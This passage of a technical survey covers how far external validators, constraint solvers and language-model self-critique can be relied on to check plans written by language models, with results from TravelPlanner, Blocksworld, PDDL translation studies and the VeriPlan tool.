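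In one TravelPlanner experiment, accommodation that a critic had rejected as unsuitable was deleted from the data. GPT-4o's score rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, though GPT-4o mini's barely changed. Removing a bad option seems more effective than telling the model not to choose it. The ordinary loop, without deletion, scored 21.1% here but 23.9% in the main experiment. That difference is five requests out of 180, so small gaps between scores may not mean much.

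In their 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-3.5-Turbo improved about sixfold on TravelPlanner within ten rounds, from a cited baseline of 0.7%, or seven successes in 1,000 test requests. The loop with the critics ran on a different set of 180 requests, on which GPT-3.5-Turbo went from no successes to nine (5%). The multiple means very little when the baseline is so close to zero. GPT-4-Turbo's rise from 4.4% to 20.6% in the same study is better evidence that the critics helped.

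### Using a constraint solver instead

In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a language model translates the travel request into formal constraints, and a program called Z3, rather than the model, finds an itinerary that satisfies them. Z3 is an *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), which determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once and, if so, returns values that make them true.

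For the translation, the model first describes the constraints step by step in English, following three worked examples, and then turns each step into Python code. A five-day trip to two cities, for example, involves three journeys. If we number the days from 0 to 4 and call the journey dates *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, the code requires *d*₁ = 0, *d*₃ = 4 and 0 < *d*₂ < 4. Further conditions cover flights, hotels, restaurants and the budget. The solver considers all the conditions together, which is very difficult for the drafting model.

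| Method on TravelPlanner | Language model | Met every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4% |
| Single attempt | o1-preview | 10.0% |
| Critics | GPT-4-Turbo | 20.6% |
| Critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.0% |
| Critics | o1-preview | 65% |
| Solver | Mistral Large | 66.7% |
| Solver | GPT-4 | 93.3% |
| Solver | Claude 3 Opus | 93.3% |

Hao and colleagues report all the o1-preview figures, including the 65% from other researchers' work. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and have since been overtaken, so the table is useful for comparing the methods but not for judging current models. The best scores in the table all depend on an external program.

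With GPT-4, the solver method cost $0.74 per request and took about four minutes. Most of that time went into writing the code, and the solver itself ran for only 38 seconds. The solver can be slow on difficult problems, and 1.3% of requests reached its 30-minute limit.

A solver can also prove that a request is impossible and identify the constraints that conflict, whereas a loop with critics runs out of rounds. In one case there was no flight from St. Petersburg to Rockford, so the language model looked up other destinations and suggested one. The user can accept or refuse such a change. Hao and colleagues tested this on 39 impossible requests for international Christmas trips, with simulated users who refused to give up one preference, such as the budget. Within 20 rounds, the system found a workable trip in 81.6% of cases on average, compared with 25.2% for the language model without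 the solver.

The solver guarantees only that an itinerary meets the constraints the language model wrote, and the model can omit a constraint or get it wrong. With Claude 3 Opus, the system delivered itineraries for about 954 of the 1,000 test requests, and about 15 of those itineraries broke a rule of the benchmark. The prompt is short, but people had to write its examples of how to express TravelPlanner's rules, which amounted to much of the work of building a formal model. GPT-4's score fell from 93.3% to 86.7% when another language model paraphrased the prompts.

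For trips like those in TravelPlanner, the solver is clearly the better choice because the rules are precise, the options are in a database, and it is useful to know when no trip is possible. Critics are better when a requirement is hard to write as a formula but easy to test, for example by running a simulation or checking whether a booking system accepts a reservation. TravelPlanner doesn't test Kambhampati and colleagues' argument that solvers limit what a problem can express, because a solver can handle all 13 of the benchmark's rules.

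### Valid trips that nobody would want

Hao and colleagues give a sample itinerary for three people travelling from Atlanta to Minnesota for five days. The travellers have $7,900, don't want to drive and need accommodation that allows parties. In the solver's plan, they take a 16-hour, 26-minute taxi ride to Minneapolis, then visit a sculpture garden and go out to dinner on the same day. On day 5 they have lunch in St. Cloud and then take a taxi home, which takes 17 hours and 19 minutes. The taxis cost $3,845 in total. No rule limits the time spent on the road or requires the travellers to be home by the end of the last day.

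LLM-Modulo leaves such concerns to its soft critics, which may themselves be language models because the guarantee depends only on the hard critics. (TravelPlanner uses "hard constraint" differently, for anything the traveller explicitly asks for.)

The travel studies didn't really use soft critics this way. The earlier one described its common-sense rules as style critics, but it rejected any itinerary that broke even one of them. That makes sense for some of the rules, because a hotel may well refuse a booking shorter than its minimum stay. But whether to eat at the same restaurant twice is a matter of taste. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people differ about what counts as common sense and that the criteria reflect their own consensus.

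A rule against 16-hour taxi rides is easy to add, but someone has to think of it first. Travellers often don't mention such preferences because they seem obvious or only occur to them when they see a bad itinerary. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) criticises earlier benchmarks for giving too little attention to these implicit preferences. It includes conversations in which the model has to draw them out of the user, and requests the model should recognise as beyond its abilities. Asking questions can reveal some preferences that the rules miss, but the traveller still needs to read the itinerary before paying for it.

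## Language models checking their own plans

Writing validators and critics takes work, and the travel studies show how easily their rules leave out something obvious. Asking a language model whether a plan is good would be simpler. The model that drafted the plan can also check it, which researchers call self-critique or self-verification.

A checker can accept an invalid plan (a *false acceptance*) or reject a valid one (a *false rejection*). VAL makes these mistakes only when it has a bug, but a language model makes both kinds regularly. Whether the model's checks help depends on how often it makes each kind.

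### GPT-4 as its own checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, had GPT-4 check its own answers in three domains where a short program can tell right from wrong:

- *Game of 24*: combine four given numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. A mathematics library, SymPy, checks the result.
- *Graph colouring*: colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour, using as few colours as possible. The checker compares the two ends of every connection.
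- *Planning*: ordinary Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, with VAL as the checker.

GPT-4 first generates an answer. It then receives a separate prompt containing the problem and that answer, and outputs a verdict on whether the answer is correct, along with a description of any errors. If the verdict is "correct", the loop ends. Otherwise, the next prompt includes the criticism and all the earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds.

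The researchers also ran the loop with a sound external checker in place of GPT-4's own checks. The earlier comparison of VAL's feedback messages in Blocksworld used these runs. The versions without feedback repeat the original prompt, with no history, until the checker accepts an answer. The table shows how many of 100 problems each version solved.

| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
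|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound checker, all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Sound checker, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound checker, only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound checker, no feedback, 15 attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Sound checker, no feedback, 25 attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers, no checker | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

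GPT-4's success rate at graph colouring fell almost to zero when it checked its own answers. It solved two fewer problems in Game of 24 and four fewer in Mystery Blocksworld, which could be chance, and its score in Blocksworld rose. Only the colouring result is strong evidence of the "significant performance collapse" that Stechly and colleagues describe across most domains.

The sound checker helped in every domain. Outside Blocksworld, the content of its feedback made little difference, and 25 attempts without feedback did better than attempts with any kind of feedback. Attempts without feedback also use fewer tokens per round because the prompt doesn't grow. Most of the benefit came from having many guesses and a reliable way to recognise a right one. Taking the most common of 15 answers, without a checker, barely helped.

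The same may be true of Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method in which GPT-4 rates partial solutions during a search. It solved 74% of these Game of 24 problems and cost about as much as 150 attempts with written-out reasoning. Stechly and colleagues solved 70% with 150 direct attempts checked with SymPy.

### Valid answers that GPT-4 turned down

The researchers measured GPT-4's checking separately by showing it a mix of correct answers, answers with a deliberate error, random answers and some of its own.

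| | Valid answers rejected | Invalid answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 213 of 1,029 (20.7%) | 320 of 3,071 (10.4%) |
| Graph colouring | 113 of 118 (95.8%) | 25 of 382 (6.5%) |
| Blocksworld | 24 of 155 (15.5%) | 64 of 345 (18.6%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 100 of 103 (97.1%) | 2 of 397 (0.5%) |

Overall accuracy hides these errors. GPT-4 judged 79.6% of the Mystery Blocksworld plans correctly, but a checker that rejected everything would have scored 79.4%, because most of the plans were invalid. In graph colouring, GPT-4's 72.4% was worse than the 76.4% that blanket rejection would have achieved. (The published accuracy for Blocksworld, 71.8%, doesn't fit the error counts, which imply 82.4%.)

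The false rejections explain why more rounds lowered the quality of the answers. When GPT-4 rejects a valid colouring, the loop generates another, which is probably invalid, so each further round adds a chance of losing a correct answer.

A model's criticisms can also make its answers worse. In one published run, GPT-4 had to colour a network of 14 points and 17 connections so that no two connected points had the same colour. Its second draft had one fault, which was giving the same colour to points 3 and 11. Changing point 3 to the first colour would have solved the puzzle. GPT-4 missed this fault and objected to three other pairs, none of them connected. Its next draft had two faults, and the run never produced a valid colouring. In a Game of 24 problem, GPT-4 rejected an answer and offered (11 − 2) × 5 + 8 as the correct one, but that equals 53, not 24.

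A language model can correctly reject a plan without correctly explaining why it fails. Of the Blocksworld plans GPT-4 wrote, 40 contained an impossible step. When GPT-4 checked these plans, it rejected 25 but never correctly identified the step and the unmet precondition.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict helped only in Game of 24, where false rejections fell to 4.3%, false acceptances fell to 0.2%, and the loop solved 32 problems instead of 3. This took 17 times as much output text, and the loop still solved more problems, 38, with SymPy as the checker. In Blocksworld the loop solved 53 problems, about as many as before, and in graph colouring it solved none.

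### What an imperfect checker does

Some algebra shows how much an acceptance is worth. Suppose a share *p* of all drafts is valid, and the checker accepts a valid draft with probability *b* and an invalid one with probability *a*. Then *pb* of all drafts are valid and accepted, while (1 − *p*)*a* are invalid and accepted. The valid share of the accepted plans is therefore

*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

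A checker that accepts 90% of valid plans (*b* = 0.9) and 10% of invalid ones (*a* = 0.1) gives good protection behind a strong generator but poor protection behind a weak one. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are valid, it accepts 90 of them and 90 of the 900 invalid ones, so only 50% of the accepted plans are valid. If 900 are valid, it accepts 810 of them and 10 of the 100 invalid ones, so 98.8% of the accepted plans are valid.

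The checker multiplies the ratio of valid to invalid plans by *b*/*a*, which is nine in this example. A ratio of 1 to 9 becomes 1 to 1, and 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1. The next table keeps *b* at 0.9 and varies *a*, the rate of false acceptance.

| Valid drafts | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 17% |
| 50% | 100% | 90% | 64% |
| 90% | 100% | 98.8% | 94% |

The first column describes a sound validator, which never accepts a bad plan. When it rejects a good plan, the only effect is that the generator has to write more drafts. If a validator sometimes accepts bad plans, the quality of the output depends on the generator again.

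GPT-4 did worse at checking graph colourings. It accepted 4.2% of the valid colourings and 6.5% of the invalid ones, so *b*/*a* is below one. With 16% of drafts valid, only about 11% of the accepted colourings would be valid. The counts are so small that this difference could be due to chance, but GPT-4's approval was clearly no sign of a valid colouring. Its approval was a better sign of validity in Blocksworld. Of 100 of its own plans, it accepted 53 of the 55 valid ones and 17 of the 45 invalid ones, so 76% of the accepted plans were valid.

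The formula requires estimates of *a* and *b*, which *Noisy but Valid* (2026) obtains by running the judge on a small set of answers with known labels. These estimates can then be used to correct the judge's figures on unlabelled answers, because the share the judge accepts is *a* + (*b* − *a*)*p*. If the checker in the example accepts 26% of a new batch, about 20% of the batch is valid.

In practice, *a* and *b* vary with which model writes the drafts, although the formula treats them as fixed. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers to problems with known solutions. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while stronger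 ones more often built a consistent argument on an early mistake.

Accepting many invalid answers removes much of the benefit of checking a strong generator's output. If 90% of the generator's answers are valid, a checker that accepts every valid answer and 83% of the invalid ones (*a* = 0.83) raises the valid share only to 91.6%.

### Self-critique that worked

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind report much better results in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer model than GPT-4, and put 16 solved examples in most of the planning prompts. To critique a plan, they prompt the model to follow VAL's procedure in text, taking each action in turn, looking up its preconditions, verifying them and writing out the resulting state. The model can criticise and revise its plan for up to ten rounds, and they use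 VAL only to score the final plan.

| | Single attempt | Self-critique | Feedback from VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder problems | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |

In the first and third rows, the model judged each plan five times and the majority verdict was used. Its remaining errors were mostly accepting incorrect plans, whereas GPT-4's main problem in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld had been rejecting correct solutions.

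VAL measured these gains, so they are real, but they depended on the prompt. In tests on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, the full prompt raised the success rate from about 56% to 79.5%. Removing the domain definition lowered the rate to 74.4%, and also removing the instructions on preconditions and resulting states lowered it to 64.0%. When the prompt called only for step-by-step reasoning instead of a check of every action, the rate was 57.5%, hardly better than a single attempt. With this prompt, the model also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.4 calls per problem instead of 6.1, evidently because it was approving plans it had not examined properly.

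The model matters as well as the prompt, since step-by-step checking hadn't helped GPT-4 in Blocksworld. With the same method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% in Blocksworld and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, while the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve.

### Reasoning models and judges from other families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reasoning models, which write out a long chain of text before answering, are the best at checking themselves. It covers 37 openly available models and nine tasks with known answers. It measures *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct (the valid share from the formula above) minus the share of all answers that are correct. In 144 pairings of a solver and a checker, verifier gain predicted fairly well how much the solver improved when it could retry until the checker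 approved.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker from a different model family, such as a Qwen model checking a Llama model. Reasoning training made the Qwen models much better at solving problems and improved their checking of answers from other families, but it also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

One likely reason is that reasoning models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 1–2% for two older model families. If a model misses an error in this first check, it may well miss it again in a second. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the solver's.

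But a separate judge isn't necessarily strict. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models judged feedback that language models had written on faulty programs. They typically accepted at least 96% of the valid feedback but rejected at most 25% of the invalid. If a judge accepts 96% of valid items (*b* = 0.96) and 75% of invalid ones (*a* = 0.75), a batch that is half valid becomes 56% valid after the check, which hardly justifies running it.

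Using several verifiers, or training one for the job, can help. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines several unreliable verifiers and gets closer to the results of a perfect verifier than the other methods it tests. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025), a programming model works with a trained verifier and can delete the last few pieces of text and try again. This made the model's test cases for Python functions more accurate and saved computation.

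### Who checks the judge?

Some studies measure a judge against known answers, while others count its approval as success. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) does both. Its judges read action sequences recorded by people operating a simulated household robot, and flag unnecessary, contradictory and missing steps. A second model makes the corrections, and the process repeats until the judge flags nothing more or five rounds have passed.

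People labelled 1,408 of the actions so that the researchers could measure the judges' first pass:

| Judge | Faulty steps found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 71% |

These are good results for judges that have only a text prompt and no simulator. But they are rates per step, and one faulty step can make a plan fail. If a plan has three faults and a judge has an independent 80% chance of finding each, it finds all three only about half the time. The judges tended to miss faults that depend on distant steps, such as picking up an object long before using it. They also flagged some necessary steps, such as picking up a plate for the second time while setting the table.

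The study's summary reports "up to 90% recall and 100% precision", but no judge achieved both. When o4-mini found 90% of the faults, only 80% of its flags were correct, and DeepSeek-R1 found at most 68% of the faults. The study also reports that 96.5% of sequences "converged" within three rounds. This means only that the judge had stopped flagging faults, so a judge that approved everything would converge in the first round.

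Agreement with human judges is better evidence, though it can mislead when faults are rare. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the researchers agreed in 43 of 50 cases with a model's verdict on whether a web task had succeeded. With a sample of that size, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 93%, and the figure doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

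Even current models can look accurate while missing most faults. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested how well models find faulty items in grammar tests. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, agreed with the human reference on 90% of items but found only 39% of the faulty ones, and about four in five of the items it flagged were not faulty. It did as well as one human judge, but not as well as a panel of three. Its agreement was high because most items were valid. Grammar items aren't plans, but a checker of mostly valid plans can look accurate for the same reason.

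*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was good at spotting mathematical solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed faults and false alarms, was 0.90 when measured against the judgements of human experts.

Kambhampati suspects that self-critique has a good reputation partly because people use it for tasks such as improving essays. Nobody can write a sound validator for an essay, so it is hard to show that the model's criticism was wrong.

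### Is checking easier for a language model?

Proponents of self-critique usually argue that checking a plan is easier than generating one. This is often true for a program, as VAL shows. Kambhampati objects that the difference in computational difficulty is irrelevant if a language model works by approximate retrieval.

Results on graph colouring support him, at least for GPT-4. Finding a valid colouring is a hard problem, but checking one takes a single pass over the connections. Yet GPT-4 found a valid colouring for 16% of the problems and recognised only 4% of the valid ones it saw. *ACPBench* (2024), a test of seven planning skills, likewise found that validating a plan was one of the two hardest for language models.

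A check that is easy for a program can still require many small steps, and a language model may get any of them wrong. To accept a valid colouring with 17 connections, it has to judge all 17 correctly. If it had a 17% chance of misjudging each one, it would reject 96% of valid colourings, about as many as GPT-4 did. But it rejects an invalid colouring if it reports any error, even one that isn't there. This would explain why GPT-4's rejections were often right when its reasons were wrong. Longer plans have the same problem. A model that checks each action with 99% reliability has a 90% chance of checking 10 actions without a mistake, but only a 61% chance of checking 50.

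Newer results are more favourable to self-checking. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to very difficult mathematics problems, and human annotators judged whether each step was correct. The share of steps each model judged correctly was larger than the share it had written correctly. The two shares would be equal if a model had approved every step, so the models detected some of their own errors.

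The gains also depend on the type of task. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than in factual questions. A filled-in Sudoku contains everything needed to check it, whereas checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it. In a travel plan, the total price can be checked by adding up the listed prices, but checking that a museum opens on Mondays requires knowledge from outside the plan. *The Future of Facts* (2026) disputes that the advantage of checking disappears for facts in general and attributes its apparent absence to facts that are well covered in the training data.

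Even in mathematics, the advantage can disappear on hard problems, because a model often checks an answer by solving the problem again. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers rejected more correct answers as the problems got harder. In 39% of these false rejections on hard problems, the checker had made a mistake in its own solution.

Checking is therefore easier for a language model mainly when the plan and the rules contain all the necessary information and the model works through every step in writing. Blocksworld meets both conditions, but VAL can check Blocksworld plans with almost no computation and no mistakes. Bohnet and colleagues argue that most practical tasks have no external checker like VAL. Such tasks usually lack a complete list of preconditions too, and self-critique in Blocksworld worked best when the prompt included one.

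## Validators whose rules a language model wrote

Writing every action's preconditions and effects in PDDL takes a specialist. A language model can draft them in seconds, but a validator or planner will apply the draft as written, including any mistakes.

### GPT-4 drafts the actions and people correct them

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write PDDL for 41 actions. Graduate students who knew PDDL well checked the drafts and found 59 errors: 53 in Household (a domestic robot's tasks), four in Tyreworld (changing flat tyres) and two in Logistics. Tyreworld and Logistics come from planning competitions, and GPT-4 had probably seen PDDL versions of them during training, so Household is a better guide to how it performs in a new domain.

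Only three of the errors were syntax errors, which a parser can find. The other 56 were factual, meaning the PDDL was well formed but described the action wrongly. GPT-4 needed 59 feedback messages to correct these, so one message was usually enough. A planner then used the corrected files to solve 48 tasks.

In one factual error about picking up an object, GPT-4 overlooked that other objects might be on top of it. In Blocksworld, an object is "clear" when nothing is on top of it.

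### What one missing precondition does

The same mistake in the Blocksworld file would look like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?b))
  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?b)) (not (ontable ?b))))
```

The only change is that `(clear ?b)` is missing from the preconditions. In the earlier four-block puzzle, red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red. With the correct file, VAL rejected the plan *pick up orange, stack orange on red* at step 1. With the faulty file, the simulation runs as follows.

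| Step | Preconditions, all true | Facts on the list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up orange | orange is on the table; hand is empty | hand holds orange; yellow is on orange; red is on blue; blue is on the table; red is clear; yellow is clear |
| 2. Stack orange on red | hand holds orange; red is clear | orange is on red; orange is clear; hand is empty; yellow is on orange; red is on blue; blue is on the table; yellow is clear |

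The last list includes "orange is on red", so VAL accepts the plan. On the real table, the hand reaches for orange while yellow is still on top of it. The hand will bump into yellow, knock it off or lift both blocks together.

The final list also contains both "yellow is on orange" and "orange is clear". A person would notice the contradiction, but no rule in the file forbids the combination.

A planner that looks for the shortest plan would make matters worse. The shortest plan has four steps under the correct rules but two under the faulty ones, so the planner would choose the impossible two-step plan. Back-prompting doesn't help either, because VAL finds no error to send back to the language model.

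Rules that are too strict usually cause less trouble. If the draft required the hand to be holding a block before picking it up, the planner would find no plan, and somebody would look into it. Rules that are too loose can go unnoticed until someone carries out a plan.

Testing the file on plans known to work won't reveal the missing precondition, because removing a precondition never makes a valid plan invalid. The correct four-step plan still passes. The mistake shows up only if someone tests a plan that should fail.

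### Translating only the problem

The risk is smaller if the model never writes the action definitions. In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) assumed that a human expert supplies the domain file, which defines the actions. GPT-4 wrote only the problem file, and Fast Downward searched for a plan.

They tested this on 20 problems in each of seven domains. The system found an optimal plan for 90% of the Blocksworld problems, whereas GPT-4 on its own wrote an optimal plan for 15% and a valid one for 30%. The success rate was 85% in Storage, which involves moving crates with hoists, and zero in Floortile, where robots paint patterns on a floor. In Tyreworld, the planner usually ran out of time looking for an optimal plan, and the success rate rose from 10% to 90% when any valid plan was accepted.

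When GPT-4 was not first given a solved translation, the system failed in all seven domains. In a Blocksworld example, GPT-4 made up the term `(empty)` for the empty hand and left out the fact that one block was on the table.

Most of the remaining failures also came from faulty problem files. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 left tiles disconnected, so the planner found no plan. These failures were visible. But if GPT-4 had written "red is on orange" instead of "orange is on red", the planner would have produced a plan for the wrong tower, and VAL would have confirmed that the plan was valid.

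### Solvable files that describe the wrong problem

In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier studies, including Liu and colleagues' work, for judging a translation by whether a planner can solve it. *Planetarium* instead compares the model's problem file with a reference file.

Two correct files can look different. For example, a goal that puts all four blocks in one tower does not need to state that the bottom block is on the table, because that follows from the rest. Zuo and colleagues' program first adds these implied facts to both goals. It then turns each file into a network of objects and facts and tests whether the two networks match, ignoring the objects' names. If they do, the files describe the same problem.

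GPT-4o translated nearly 16,000 test descriptions from three domains, with the domain file in the prompt:

| GPT-4o's problem files | Share |
|---|---|
| A program could read the file | 96.1% |
| A plan existed for it | 94.4% |
| It described the requested problem | 24.8% |

About three in four of the solvable files were therefore wrong. A user who checked only that the planner found a plan and that VAL accepted it would have noticed almost none of these errors.

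The gap overstates how often GPT-4o misunderstood the request, though. Many errors came from labelling objects with types, such as "b1 is a block", in domains that don't use types. These labels break the rules of the file but don't change what the user meant.

A file can fail the comparison and still lead to a good plan. Suppose the user wants orange on red, and the model writes the goal as both orange on red and red on blue. These are different problems, because the first allows red to move, but the usual four-step plan solves both. Zuo and colleagues measured whether the translation was accurate, which is a stricter test than whether the plan would have satisfied the user. The 24.8% is for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so it is not a guide to current ones.

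### Repairing the rules with feedback

Two studies from 2026 send feedback from validators and planners to the model that wrote the PDDL. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, repair domain files, using two kinds of feedback:

- *Plan feedback* starts from plans that are valid under the true rules. VAL checks them against the model's draft rules, and the model hears about any plan that VAL rejects.
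- *Landmark feedback* works in the other direction. A landmark here is a set of actions of which every valid plan must contain at least one. A planner generates plans from the draft rules, and the model hears about any plan that lacks a landmark.

The missing "clear" precondition shows why the direction matters. Plan feedback would miss it, because all the good plans still pass. Landmark feedback would catch the loose rule, because the two-step plan never unstacks yellow from orange, which every solution to the four-block puzzle has to do under the true rules.

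Oswald and colleagues score a draft by averaging the share of true plans that are valid under the draft and the share of the draft's plans that are valid under the true rules. If the planner produced only the two-step and the four-step plan from the faulty Blocksworld file, the shares would be 100% and 50%. The file would score 75%, even though its shortest plan is impossible.

Across eight domains, gpt-5-mini's drafts scored 54% on average without feedback, 64% with plan feedback and 71% with landmark feedback. Using both kinds together and searching among several possible repairs also gave 71%. Feedback didn't help in Blocksworld, where the first drafts already scored 80%.

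The study emphasises that gpt-5-mini, with both kinds of feedback and the search, reached a perfect score at least once in every domain, but it had 20 attempts at each. Only 34 of the 160 runs were perfect, compared with 17 without feedback. Someone without the true rules could not have told which runs were perfect. The feedback also depended on the true rules, since the plans and landmarks came from them.

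Landmarks may still be useful when no true domain file exists, because someone who has never seen PDDL can often name an unavoidable step, such as taking the yellow block off first.

In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues repair problem files and leave the domain file alone. If a validator can't read the file or Fast Downward can't solve it, the model receives the error and makes a small correction, for up to five rounds. In one Logistics example, the model had left out a connection between two locations, so no truck could reach the destination. The feedback led the model to add the missing fact.

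Most of the improvement came from training the model on correct translations beforehand. For Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, training raised the solvable share of the readable files from 9.7% to 80.1%. The feedback loop added only 0.6 points. (The study also reports how often the resulting plans agreed with the reference plans, but those rates are higher than the share of files that were solvable at all, which makes them hard to interpret.)

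The loop stops as soon as the planner finds a plan, which is risky outside a benchmark. Two places may be unconnected in the file because no real road connects them. If the model added one to the file, the planner could find a plan that nobody could carry out. Jiang and colleagues tell the model to preserve the meaning of the task, but all their test problems had solutions, so the results don't show whether it would invent a road when the task is impossible.

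All of these studies had something to compare the model's output with:

| Study | What the model wrote | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Actions | Judgement of graduate students expert in PDDL |
| Liu and colleagues | Problem files | An expert's domain file and reference problem files |
| Zuo and colleagues | Problem files | Reference problem files |
| Oswald and colleagues | Domain files | A domain file written by hand |
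| Jiang and colleagues | Problem files | The files from which a program generated the English descriptions |

A company that asks a language model for a domain file usually has none of these, because if it already had a correct file, it wouldn't need the model to write one. That leaves a person who knows what the rules should be to check the model's file.

### VeriPlan and the person who approves the rules

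Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, built a planning tool for people who know nothing about formal rules. It has three main parts:

- The *rule translator* uses GPT-4 to find the rules in the user's request and turn them into temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "A must happen before B". GPT-4 then translates them back into English, and the user ticks the correct ones or asks for a new version.
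- The *flexibility sliders* set how strictly each rule applies. At 100%, breaking the rule invalidates the plan. At lower settings the tool tests the rule less often, and a violation only produces a notice.
- The *model checker*, an existing program, tests GPT-4's plan against the approved rules and reports which ones it breaks. GPT-4 gets up to three attempts before the user has to change something.

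Twelve people tried the full tool and three reduced versions: one without the sliders, one without the translator, and GPT-4 alone. They rated the full tool higher than GPT-4 alone for output quality, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. Removing the translator lowered the same three ratings. Removing the sliders significantly lowered only the usefulness rating, and the evidence for that was weak (p = 0.047).

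In interviews, eight participants said that reviewing the rules helped them make sure GPT-4 had understood them, and five said it made up for disorganised requests. Even in these short sessions, five participants gave up on the version without the translator after at most two attempts, because the tool had misread their rules and they couldn't correct the mistakes.

The sliders could also lead people to relax a rule when the drafted plans are at fault. In one scenario, a counsellor must take three family members to another room one at a time, without leaving either of two hostile pairs alone together. Lee and colleagues describe a user who, after several failed plans, relaxes a rule so that the counsellor can take two people at once. But the original problem, a version of the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, has a seven-trip solution in which the counsellor brings one person back to the waiting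 room. Like VAL, the model checker doesn't search for plans, so the user can't tell whether the rules or the drafts are to blame.

Approving a rule in English doesn't guarantee that the formal version is right, either. The researchers wrote a set of example translations for GPT-4 to follow. One translates "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" into a formula with an operator that means "at some point in the future". Read literally, the formula doesn't require the party to be on Wednesday, so a party on Friday would satisfy it. A user who sees only the English sentence has no reason to object.

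The study can't show how often this happens. It used questionnaires and interviews, and didn't measure how many of the final plans were valid or how many wrong rules the participants approved. It also had only twelve participants, recruited through university mailing lists. Even if all twelve had caught every wrong rule, the result would be compatible with about 22% of users missing one.

### Is checking the rules once enough?

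Guan and colleagues argue that people should correct the domain model at the start instead of correcting every plan, and the LLM-Modulo design relies on the same idea. This can save people a lot of work. The 59 feedback messages average about 1.2 per task over the 48 tasks, and that average falls with every further task that uses the same actions.

This applies only to the actions, however. Each task has a new starting state and a new goal, which GPT-4o often got wrong in Planetarium, so someone has to check them every time. The same is true of the constraint solver for travel, where a model translated each new request.

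A single check also has to be very good to find every error. If a reviewer had a 95% chance of finding each of the 53 Household errors, the chance of finding them all would be only about 7%, and on average two or three would remain. Omissions are especially easy to miss because there is no faulty line to notice. Unlike an error overlooked in a single plan, an error in an action's rules can affect every plan that uses the action.

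A careful review is also more worthwhile when the rules will be used for longer. A warehouse robot may use the same few actions for years, while the rules for one family's week are out of date by the next. VeriPlan started its translation over for each new request, and three participants asked for it to remember earlier rules.

For a stable set of actions, one thorough review is a reasonable start, but the approval should be provisional. When a plan passes the validator and fails in practice, someone should correct the domain file and keep the failed plan as a test, much as programmers do with bugs. The test will fail if a later version of the rules accepts that plan again.

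## Reasoning models with and without a validator: accuracy and price

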